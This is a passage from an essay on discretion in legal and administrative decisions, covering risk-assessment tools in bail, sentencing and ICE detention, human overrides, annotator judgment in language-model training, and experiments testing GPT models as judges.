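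Many tools also turn the number into a label before a judge sees it. Eaglin points out that a 10 percent chance of arrest can be "low", "medium" or "high" risk depending on where the developers put the cutoffs. A judge who reads "high risk" may assume the defendant will probably reoffend. In the example, if the developers had set the cutoff for "high risk" at 15 percent, 70 percent of the people with that label would not reoffend.

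### One detention tool, several versions

U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made most of these choices in a single software tool and then kept changing them. Since 2012, ICE has used the tool to recommend which immigrants to detain while it tries to deport them. Evans and Koulish sued for the scoring rules and published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). The tool adds up points for danger to the public and for the risk that a person will flee, and converts each total into low, medium or high risk. A table then turns the two ratings into a recommendation, which at first could be release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor.

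Consider a man who entered the country years ago, has a work permit, and has long lived at the same address with his wife, an American citizen. He has two traffic offenses from the last five years and no other record. The first three main versions of the tool all rate him a low flight risk because of his family and home, so the recommendation in his case depends on the traffic offenses.

| Rules in force from | Points for two traffic offenses | Highest score that counts as low danger | Recommendation |
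|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 | 4 | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 | 3 | Supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | 0 | 3 | Release |

The man is the same, but ICE changed the tool's rules. It lowered the cutoff by one point in 2014 and stopped giving points for ordinary traffic offenses in 2015. Anyone who checked the tool for consistency in any one of these years would have found that it treated people like him alike.

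Evans and Koulish found that ICE revised the tool in 2014 to reduce overrides, not because of new evidence about risk. Supervisors had often overridden its recommendations, especially to detain people with criminal records. ICE headquarters told its field offices that the new scores would bring recommendations closer to the agency's priorities and to the decisions officers were already making, so supervisors would need to override the tool less often. Evans and Koulish found no evidence that people with low scores had been released and gone on to commit crimes. The tool was meant to base officers' decisions on risk, but its designers had changed how it measured risk to match existing practice.

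In the 2015 revision, ICE gave 14 flight-risk points to anyone who had entered without authorization after January 1, 2014, because President Obama had made recent arrivals a priority for deportation. Nine points were enough for a high rating. ICE also stopped counting whether a person had previously fled from immigration authorities. A newcomer who had never missed a hearing could therefore get a higher flight-risk score than someone who had already absconded. The revision ended bond recommendations as well, a change The Intercept (2020) also found in records obtained by a civil liberties group.

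Some of the changes made the tool more lenient. The 2014 version gave more credit for family ties and began recommending release for some people with a medium flight risk. The tool also gave a drunk-driving charge as many points as the most serious crimes when recommending whether to detain someone, but dropped those extra points when recommending how secure the facility should be. Evans and Koulish take this as a sign that the designers knew the charge didn't indicate much danger. This objection seems weaker than their others. The two scores could reasonably differ, because a drunk driver can be dangerous on the road but harmless in a locked building.

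### What annotators decide for a language model

The way a company trains a language model influences the decisions its customers use the model to make, though the company usually doesn't set points or thresholds for those decisions. In a common method, the company asks people called annotators to choose the better of two answers to the same request. It trains a second program, a reward model, to predict their choices, and then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly.

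*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) compares annotators to judges who apply broad legal principles. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are tired and can't concentrate. One answer lists possible causes, including a brain tumor, another tells them to see a doctor, and a third tells them not to worry. The annotator's choice depends on whether accuracy, expert advice or reassurance matters most, but the data records only which answer was chosen. Anthropic, quoted in the paper, said that it had "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI chose its annotators partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers.

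To measure this discretion, Buyl and colleagues used two public datasets of human choices between pairs of answers, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair better fit each of 21 principles from an earlier project, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". When at least one principle favored an answer and none opposed it, the annotators still chose the other answer 28.9 percent of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4 percent in Peking University's.

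Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is probably too strong. The annotators had never been given the 21 principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged what some of those principles required. GPT-4o's own choices went against the principles less than 1 percent of the time, but because GPT-4o also judged what the principles required, this mostly shows that its choices were consistent with its own judgments.

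The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs, so an annotator had to put one ahead of another. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles for the human annotators and for several models by counting which ones took priority. They compared the rankings by the percentage of pairs of principles that appeared in opposite order. Identical rankings would score zero, completely reversed ones 100 percent, and two random rankings about 50 percent on average.

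| Compared with the human annotators | Anthropic's data | Peking University's data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on their choices (Llama-3 8B) | 14% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B language model before training with the reward model | 69% | 51% |
| The same language model after that training | 71% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 16% |

The reward model learned the annotators' priorities fairly well, but the language model picked up hardly any of them. This may be partly because small models are bad at judging which of two answers is better. All of these models are from 2024, and newer ones may follow their training more closely. Still, the results suggest that a company can't assume its model has the priorities of the people who trained it, let alone those in its written principles.

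Designers also influence the result by choosing which question to ask annotators. Peking University's annotators also said which answer was more helpful and which was safer. The ranking of principles from their "helpful" choices differed from their general ranking on 26 percent of pairs, and the ranking from their "safer" choices differed on 32 percent.

These data sets contain conversations with chatbots, so we can't learn from them how a model would weigh the facts in a disability claim. But when a benefit office gives a model a vague standard, as in the Polish disability cases, the model has to interpret it. Its interpretation will partly reflect the judgments of people who compared chatbot answers without knowing that they were affecting anyone's benefits.

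### Rules and judgment in the developers' own documents

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave, but they balance rules and judgment differently. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. It says that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but often fail in situations nobody anticipated. It therefore keeps firm prohibitions for a short list of extreme cases, such as helping to make biological weapons, and tries to explain its reasons elsewhere. In Kaplow's terms, Anthropic chose standards over rules except where a mistake would be catastrophic.

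OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on who gave an instruction. Its chain of command puts some of OpenAI's rules above everything else, followed by the instructions of the business that builds a product with the model, then those of the person using it, and finally defaults that businesses or users can change. The Model Spec also calls for judgment, because models are meant to consider an instruction's purpose as well as its literal wording.

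The two approaches may lead to much the same result in a benefit office. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also give considerable trust to the business or agency that deploys it, somewhat as an employee would trust an employer. If the agency instructs the model to deny any claim with a missing document, a model from either company will probably do so in ordinary cases. If it instructs the model to request the document before deciding, some of the same people will be paid. The official who writes that instruction, perhaps in only a few minutes, has as much power over these claimants as the person who set the threshold in the detention example.

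### Are designers' choices easier to find and fix?

Supporters of algorithms can accept nearly all of this and still think moving discretion to designers is an improvement. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, including Sunstein, make this argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who rejects a job applicant can hide the real reason, or may not know it. When a company uses an algorithm, investigators can examine the data and the target its designers chose. They can also change one fact in an application and run it again, which they can't do with a manager. The argument depends on companies keeping these records and letting investigators see them, and Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require both.

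The health care program is good evidence for their view. Outside researchers, Obermeyer and colleagues, traced its racial bias to the decision to use cost as a measure of need. When they reformulated the program without that measure, the racial bias in predicting who needed extra help disappeared. If thousands of doctors had each underestimated how sick their Black patients were, nobody could have corrected them all with one change. Donohue adds that a judge is nearly as much of a black box as a proprietary risk tool, since federal judges don't have to explain in depth how they weighed each factor. Donohue also argues that open, well-tested software could answer much of the complaint about secrecy.

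But designers can record a choice explicitly without disclosing it. ICE had written down every score and threshold in its detention tool, yet its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), at first told Evans and Koulish that it had no records explaining how the tool assessed risk. They and their colleagues needed more than six years of requests, appeals and litigation to get the full set of documents. The immigration judges who reviewed detention decisions didn't see the tool's results either. Eaglin notes that the value judgments in older sentencing laws were at least visible. Anyone who reads a mandatory minimum can see which fact triggers it, but no one can tell from a risk score that its developers counted arrests or drew the line at 15 percent.

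Language models fit the argument less well. Investigators can test them by changing one fact in a file, and Buyl and colleagues showed that researchers can measure the priorities in the models' training data. But no single line of a model determines how it interprets "basic life needs", so a designer who finds a bad pattern may have to retrain the model or rewrite its instructions, then check what else has changed.

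Central control over a system makes it possible to do harm as well as to correct errors. In 2017 DHS removed "release" from the recommendations that ICE's tool could make. The department told reporters it made the change to bring the tool into line with an executive order from President Trump, according to Defense One (2018). Officers could still release people, but the tool would no longer recommend it. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect and found that releases fell by about half, from around 10 percent of all decisions to around 5 percent.

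## What happens when people can override the system?

After ICE's tool stopped recommending release in 2017, officers seldom overrode it. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, they became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though the tool made that recommendation much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

Courts have nonetheless approved risk tools largely because a person makes the final decision, as judges do under the advisory guidelines. An override lets an official account for facts the tool lacks, as when a magistrate learns that a defendant missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. It can also make the outcome depend again on which official gets the case.

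### Why courts accept risk scores

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the rating, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis argued that because the score described a group of people like him, using it denied him an individualized sentence.

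The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had reasons for it other than his risk score. Under the decision, judges can't use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. Reports that include a score must carry warnings, including one that the tool's developer keeps its formula secret. The court expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the defendant. It cited guidance from the state's corrections department, which predicted that staff would disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases.

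Indiana's highest court had reached a similar result six years earlier. Dickson (2010), in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana*, wrote for a unanimous court that scores may inform a judge's decision but not replace it. He reasoned that a judge who knows more can better fit the sentence to the person, whereas a lower court had worried that scoring undercut the judge's duty to do so. The score in that case depended partly on the discretion of a probation officer, who had to rate such things as the defendant's attitudes and use of free time. A judge who overrides the score is therefore partly replacing one person's judgment with another's.

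Both courts relied on the judge's stated reasons to show that the score had not decided the case, but those reasons are weak evidence. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without the score, but nobody can check this, and a long criminal record will nearly always provide a reason for the sentence that is independent of the score. Daly, in *Artificial Administration in Action*, reads *Loomis* as an attempt to let the tool inform moral judgment without replacing it. Daly suggests that this compromise may not last because of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a computer's advice.

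Green (2022) makes a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concludes from research on how people use such tools that people cannot reliably provide this oversight. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by making bad tools seem safe and letting agencies and vendors blame front-line staff for the tools' mistakes. Green would require an agency to show evidence that oversight works before it adopts a tool.

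### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to check whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants before trial, and an algorithm would also have released 80, but not all the same people. Misconduct here means missing court or getting arrested again.

| | People | Committed misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 8 |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 4 |
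| Only the algorithm would release | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither releases | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 (15 percent) committed misconduct. The algorithm's figure could be anywhere from 8 to 18 out of 80 (10 to 22.5 percent), because ten of the people it would have released were in jail and had no chance to miss court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The "label" is the outcome needed to score a prediction, and the judge's decisions determine whose outcomes researchers can observe.

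A researcher could assume that the ten jailed people would have behaved like released people with similar records, but whether they would have is the question in dispute. If the judge jailed them because of something missing from the data, such as a threat against a witness, they were more dangerous than their records suggest.

The random assignment of judges lets researchers avoid part of the problem. Suppose a strict judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 14 commit misconduct, and a lenient judge with a similar mix of cases releases 90, of whom 18 do. A researcher can have the algorithm choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count the misconduct among the remaining 80, because the outcomes of all 90 are known. If the algorithm's ten include six of the 18 who committed misconduct, 12 remain among the 80 released, two fewer than among the strict judge's 80.

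*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of comparison to study bail in New York City, and also simulated what would happen if an algorithm made all the decisions. The main results of the simulation, as reported in later papers, were that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people (Stevenson and Doleac, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2019) or cut the jail population by 42 percent with no more crime (Albright, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, 2025). These are estimates of what a tool could achieve if judges had no say, and almost no court uses one that way.

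### Virginia's judges and young defendants

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies. The state wanted judges to use the score to identify low-risk offenders and keep them out of prison and jail, but judges could ignore it.

Stevenson and Doleac first tested whether judges paid attention to the score. People just below the cutoff, whom the tool recommended for diversion, were almost identical to people just above it, so any gap between the two groups' sentences must come from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended.

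Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants before and after the change with defendants the tool did not cover. Judges shifted prison and jail time from people with low scores to people with high scores, but they locked up as many people as before, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Over time, judges seemed to use the score less.

This design mostly avoids the problem of selective labels because it compares outcomes for whole groups and does not require guessing how any particular prisoner would have behaved if free. The problem did affect the study of a second Virginia tool, which covered sex offenders. Most of them were still in prison when the follow-up ended, so Stevenson and Doleac did not try to measure the tool's effect on reoffending.

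Age partly explains the weak results. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The table shows how much worse young defendants fared relative to older ones after courts adopted the tool, and how much worse they would have fared if judges had always followed it.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | With judges free to override | With full compliance (simulated) |
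|---|---|---|
| Chance of prison or jail | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old may override the system while knowing that the 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend, so these overrides shouldn't be counted as errors. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken such disagreements about goals for bad prediction, and so overestimated what algorithms could gain. In the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Virginia's judges in effect decided that this trade wasn't worthwhile.

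The judges' discretion looks worse on race. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparity across the state, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. Disparity grew in the courts that responded most to the tool. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

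### What a recommendation adds to a score

Kentucky's bail judges made their decisions over the phone, in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. The officer could also tell the judge whether a points-based tool rated the defendant a low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money for the release of anyone rated low or moderate. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

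The formula was the same before and after, so Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Lenient decisions rose by about 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. Some of that increase came from judges who had not heard the ratings until the law made them mandatory. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for people near the cutoff. It even affected decisions about people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, whom any judge would already have recognized as low risk.

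Albright's explanation is that judges worry about blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge requires money bail when

P(detained) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct

where the costs are costs to the judge. Suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, at a cost of 1, and the chance of misconduct after an easy release is 15 percent, at a cost of 4. Then 0.5 is less than 0.6, and the judge requires money. If a judge who followed an official recommendation would get less of the blame, the cost of misconduct might fall to 3. The right-hand side is then 0.45, and the judge releases the same defendant without changing any prediction.

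The results fit this account, but judges may also have been deferring to the legislature, which had just told them what it wanted. Either way, whoever sets the recommendation has real power over an "advisory" system. Before the law, judges released 32 percent of defendants without money bail, and the law recommended such release for 90 percent. The state set the cutoff at 14 on a scale from 0 to 24 points, while a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

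Albright studied judges' decisions, not what defendants did afterwards. The study therefore avoids the problem of missing outcomes, but it can't show whether the additional releases were wise.

In an earlier draft, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate ratings had been about equally likely to get lenient bail. Afterwards, the rate was 10 points higher for white defendants. The main reason was that judges who handled more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation.

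If the tool had decided every case, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. A uniform rule can therefore widen a racial gap when officials are free to follow it unevenly, even if each official treats Black and white defendants alike. Something similar may be happening in New York City. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that a newer tool there recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of cases from 2021 to 2023, with consistent results across racial groups, but that judges did not follow it and were not consistent across races.

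A recommendation may also have little effect. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment in each case. Seeing it made little overall difference to the decisions. Random assignment let the researchers measure the assessment's effect on the judge's choices. They needed further assumptions to assess whether those choices were right, because they couldn't observe how people in jail would have behaved if released.

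### Which judges override well?

The most direct evidence on the quality of overrides comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

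A judge who predicts well may still override a tool because they want to release more or fewer people than it recommends. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. They compared a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, for example, with an algorithm that released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

To estimate how the algorithm's 80 percent would have behaved, Angelova and colleagues had to deal with selective labels. If one judge released everybody, no outcomes would be missing, and because cases were assigned almost at random, that judge's defendants would be representative of all the judges' defendants. No judge released everybody, but many came close. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate of each judge's defendants against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a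 release rate of 100 percent. They repeated this for people below each of a series of score cutoffs, which gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each level of release.

An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 300 additional incidents a year. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

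The basic numbers also suggest that trained judges could, surprisingly, do worse than chance. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of these committed misconduct, or about 13 of every 100 people arrested. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would have raised the total to only about 15. The 17 people in every 100 who stayed in jail would therefore have added one or two incidents, a rate of roughly 9 percent. That estimate is too imprecise to prove that the people jailed were less likely to commit misconduct than those released, but it gives no sign that they were more likely to.

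The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and in similar cases, so greater trust in it does not explain their better results. Former police officers were less likely to be in this group, but no other trait in the study, including experience and politics, predicted who would be in it.

The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used facts that the tool left out. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic facts such as race. In the court records, the weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to jail low-risk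 people. This closely resembles what *Noise* calls occasion noise.

Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and nonwhite defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of all judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps.

Individualized judgment is hard to do well in this city. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. A judge who questions the defendant and hears from both lawyers might have more to add. The measure of misconduct also includes arrests, which depend partly on the police.

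Letting only the good judges override the tool would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, even with more than three years of data. Skill does seem to be real and lasting, since judges' performance in the first half of the period predicted their performance in the second. A court could more easily teach other judges what the better ones pay attention to, though the study did not test whether that works.

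### Feedback and new information

People can predict reoffending about as well as an algorithm under some conditions. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an experiment in which people with no legal training had matched an algorithm, and got nearly the same result. But those participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without this feedback, the algorithms' lead was larger. Algorithms also did better than people on three other datasets, and when both had more information.

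Real judges don't get that kind of feedback, and the feedback they do get is lopsided because of selective labels. A judge may read in the newspaper about a dangerous person they released, but never finds out that someone they jailed was harmless. Judges who learn only from mistaken releases will probably become too cautious.

Pressure from voters doesn't seem to correct this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, the judges facing it became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They soon went back to normal, and misconduct barely changed. This supports Albright's view that judges use a recommendation partly as protection from blame.

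Unlike bail judges, parole boards can observe prisoners over time before deciding whether to release them. In *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?* (2013), the economist Ilyana Kuziemko studied Georgia, where the board had wide discretion over release dates and kept higher-risk prisoners longer. When Georgia began requiring people convicted of certain crimes to serve at least 90 percent of their sentences, those prisoners broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programs and reoffended more after release than prisoners unaffected by the change.

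The fixed sentences made release dates more consistent, but they removed a reason for prisoners to behave well and stopped the board from acting on what it had learned about them. Congress accepted the same drawbacks when it abolished federal parole in 1984. Kuziemko's result is consistent with the findings about bail. A parole board that has watched someone for years knows things that no score from the day of sentencing could include, whereas a bail judge who has spent five minutes with a file has little information that the tool lacks.

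### Advisory tools and advisory guidelines

Federal judges used their freedom after *Booker* much as the Kentucky judges used theirs. Some federal judges kept to the ranges while others often departed from them, so the differences between judges grew. In both systems, the advice still strongly influenced decisions, and a defendant's chance of benefiting from an exception depended on the judge.

The bail studies can't settle whether the federal judges used their freedom well, though. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city had one lawful aim, to prevent misconduct while releasing most people, so later events could show that an override was a mistake. Angelova and colleagues note that their method is poorly suited to sentencing because sentencing has several aims. If Brian Gall had committed another crime, his judge's prediction would have been wrong, but 36 months of probation might still have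 been the sentence he deserved.

The judges who rejected the 100-to-1 crack ratio were overriding the rule itself, not making an exception for one defendant. When many officials override a rule in the same way, its designers have a reason to review it, and Congress did later reduce the ratio. But the overrides could also be the mistake, as with the ICE supervisors whose detentions shaped the 2014 scoring rules. Selective labels make this kind of error hard to catch, because an agency can see how many people got into trouble after supervisors overrode a tool to release them, but not how many of those detained by an override would have been fine.

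## Can an AI system exercise individualized judgment?

Risk tools leave out facts that bail judges sometimes know, such as a threat against a witness. A language model can read notes that record such facts, including how violent each of the two Harris County family assaults was.

An agency might then be able to consider the details of each case and still treat like cases alike. For example, a model could read that Brian Gall had left the conspiracy years before his arrest, and give the same credit to everyone who had done that. Someone would still have to decide how much credit to give. The model would also have only the written record to work from, whereas a judge can ask questions.

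### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o on a long and complicated appeal that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. The appeal closely followed a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military leader had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

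Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants got a precedent that required no such proof, which supported upholding the conviction, and others got one that required it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the war and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The table shows roughly how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report.

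| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent but not to the defendant's character, while the judges did roughly the opposite. Posner and Saran call the model and the students formalists, who decide by the stated law alone, and the judges realists, who depart from the law when they think it would lead to the wrong result.

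The evidence about the judges is thin, though. Sympathy made a large difference only when the precedent supported conviction, and only about ten judges saw the sympathetic defendant in that version. The judges were also more likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction when the precedent supported reversal than when it supported conviction, which neither theory explains. They reversed only about eight convictions in all, and in three of those cases their written reasons suggest they had meant to uphold. GPT-4o wasn't a strict formalist, since it upheld about three quarters of convictions when the precedent supported reversal.

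Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Its opinions often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work, but only to dismiss it. They also had it read an essay by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about a murder case. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would reverse the sympathetic man's conviction. But when they told it to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. Sympathy changed its answers only when they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, and they report that it was then harsher on the sympathetic man.

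GPT-4o could describe how a less formalist judge would decide, but it didn't decide that way when told to. Posner and Saran suspect that it learned the official account of judging from its training texts.

Posner and Saran also had GPT-4o work from summaries, because the trial judgments averaged about 164,000 words, too long for the model. The summaries may have left out some of the details that made a defendant sympathetic. They later gave the full text to four newer models, testing each at two temperature settings. In three of the eight tests the model was more lenient toward the sympathetic defendant, in one it was harsher, and in the other four sympathy made no significant difference. Reading the full text may have made some models more responsive to the defendant, but not reliably.

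Posner and Saran think GPT-4o's resemblance to students counts against it, because few people believe that students would make better judges than professionals. This argument seems weaker than they suggest. Judges may learn from experience when to depart from a rule, or they may only become more comfortable ignoring rules. We can't tell which from the experiment, because nobody knows which outcome was just.

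### A car accident in two states

The second experiment used a more ordinary case, which Klerman and Spamann wrote for 61 federal judges. In it, Gary Rodgers was driving his friend Beatrice Parker when an accident severely injured her, and a court valued her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which capped such damages. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 followed the law every time, while judges did so 52 percent of the time.

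The researchers varied three things, each with two options, to make eight versions of the case (a 2×2×2 design). The first was the court. Wyoming used a rule, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota used a standard, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to mean the state where both people lived. The second was location. Either the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The third was whether Parker or Rodgers was more sympathetic.

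This design separates the effects of law and sympathy. If sympathy mattered, judges would choose Nebraska law more often when Parker was the more sympathetic party, whatever the law required. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5, so the table combines the versions that differ only in which party is more sympathetic. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 25 times on each of the eight versions.

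| Court | Accident in | Correct law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

The judges' overall score is low partly because 48 of the 61 got the South Dakota standard. Those judges were right 46 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the judges who got the Wyoming standard. Giving the two groups equal weight raises the overall score to about 61 percent.

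The two courts differ in the content of their law as well as its form, so these figures may not mean that judges follow rules better than standards. A judge who always applied the law of the state where the accident happened would get every Wyoming case right and every South Dakota case wrong, even if both states used rules. An older model, GPT-4.1, was perfectly consistent but scored 50 percent. It was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run, perhaps because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived.

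The damages cap may explain the judges' choices better. They chose the correct law in 23 of the 33 cases where it gave Parker the full amount, but in only 9 of the 28 where it limited her to $250,000. Posner and Saran suggest that some judges thought the cap unjust and used the discretion the standard gave them to avoid it, though the sample is too small to be sure. Judges had less discretion in Wyoming, and the two who avoided the cap there both relied on a "public policy" exception to the rule.

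Posner and Saran doubt that every departure was an error. The South Dakota standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened, and treats a shared home state only as "likely" to have the closest relationship to the case. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and Parker's treatment were all in Kansas. A standard arguably allows this kind of individualized judgment. But the same judge also speculated, contrary to the case file, that Rodgers had lived in Nebraska only because he was in prison there.

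Many of the other departures were plain mistakes. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who chose the "wrong" law, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states, because Rodgers had moved after the accident. But the legal test is where they lived when the accident happened. A single compliance score combines these judges with those who considered the standard and had a defensible reason for reading it differently.

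GPT-5's perfect score is also hard to interpret. In 100 South Dakota runs, it never departed from the law of the shared home state, although the standard allows departure for a good enough reason. It may have weighed the other facts each time and found them too weak, or it may have treated the standard as a rule. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it counts only one answer as correct in each version of the case.

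Two Llama models tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did, but the most advanced models did not. Posner and Saran conclude that models are becoming more formalist as they improve. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may or may not continue the trend.

### Reasons, mercy and the power to change a rule

A model that got the facts and the law right every time could still lack things people expect from a judge, such as a reason addressed to the person who loses. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's authority depends on a case-specific justification that a human judge has written and can defend. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), statistical systems can't supply one, however accurate they are, because they produce correlations instead of reasons.

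This objection applies more to a risk score than to a language model. GPT-5's opinions in the accident case discussed where Parker and Rodgers lived, where their relationship was centered, and why one precedent did not apply. A losing party could contest each of those points.

Judges' stated reasons may also leave out what influenced them, and De Oliveira's argument has to address this. None of the judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their explanations. If sympathy did influence them, the losing side could contest the stated reasons but not the real ones. De Oliveira could reply that a written reason is useful even when it isn't the judge's real motive, because an appeals court can test whether it supports the result, and the judge has to answer for it. A language model can also write a reason, but it can't take responsibility for the decision.

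Mercy is harder to assess. Suppose an agency instructs a model to shorten the sentence of anyone who has shown remorse and rebuilt their life. If everyone who qualifies gets the same reduction, some people would call it a standard reduction rather than mercy. On Aristotle's account of equity, this uniformity is not a problem, because an exception that is right for one person should also apply to anyone like them. But the instruction doesn't help people whose situations its designers failed to foresee, and they are often the people to whom mercy matters most.

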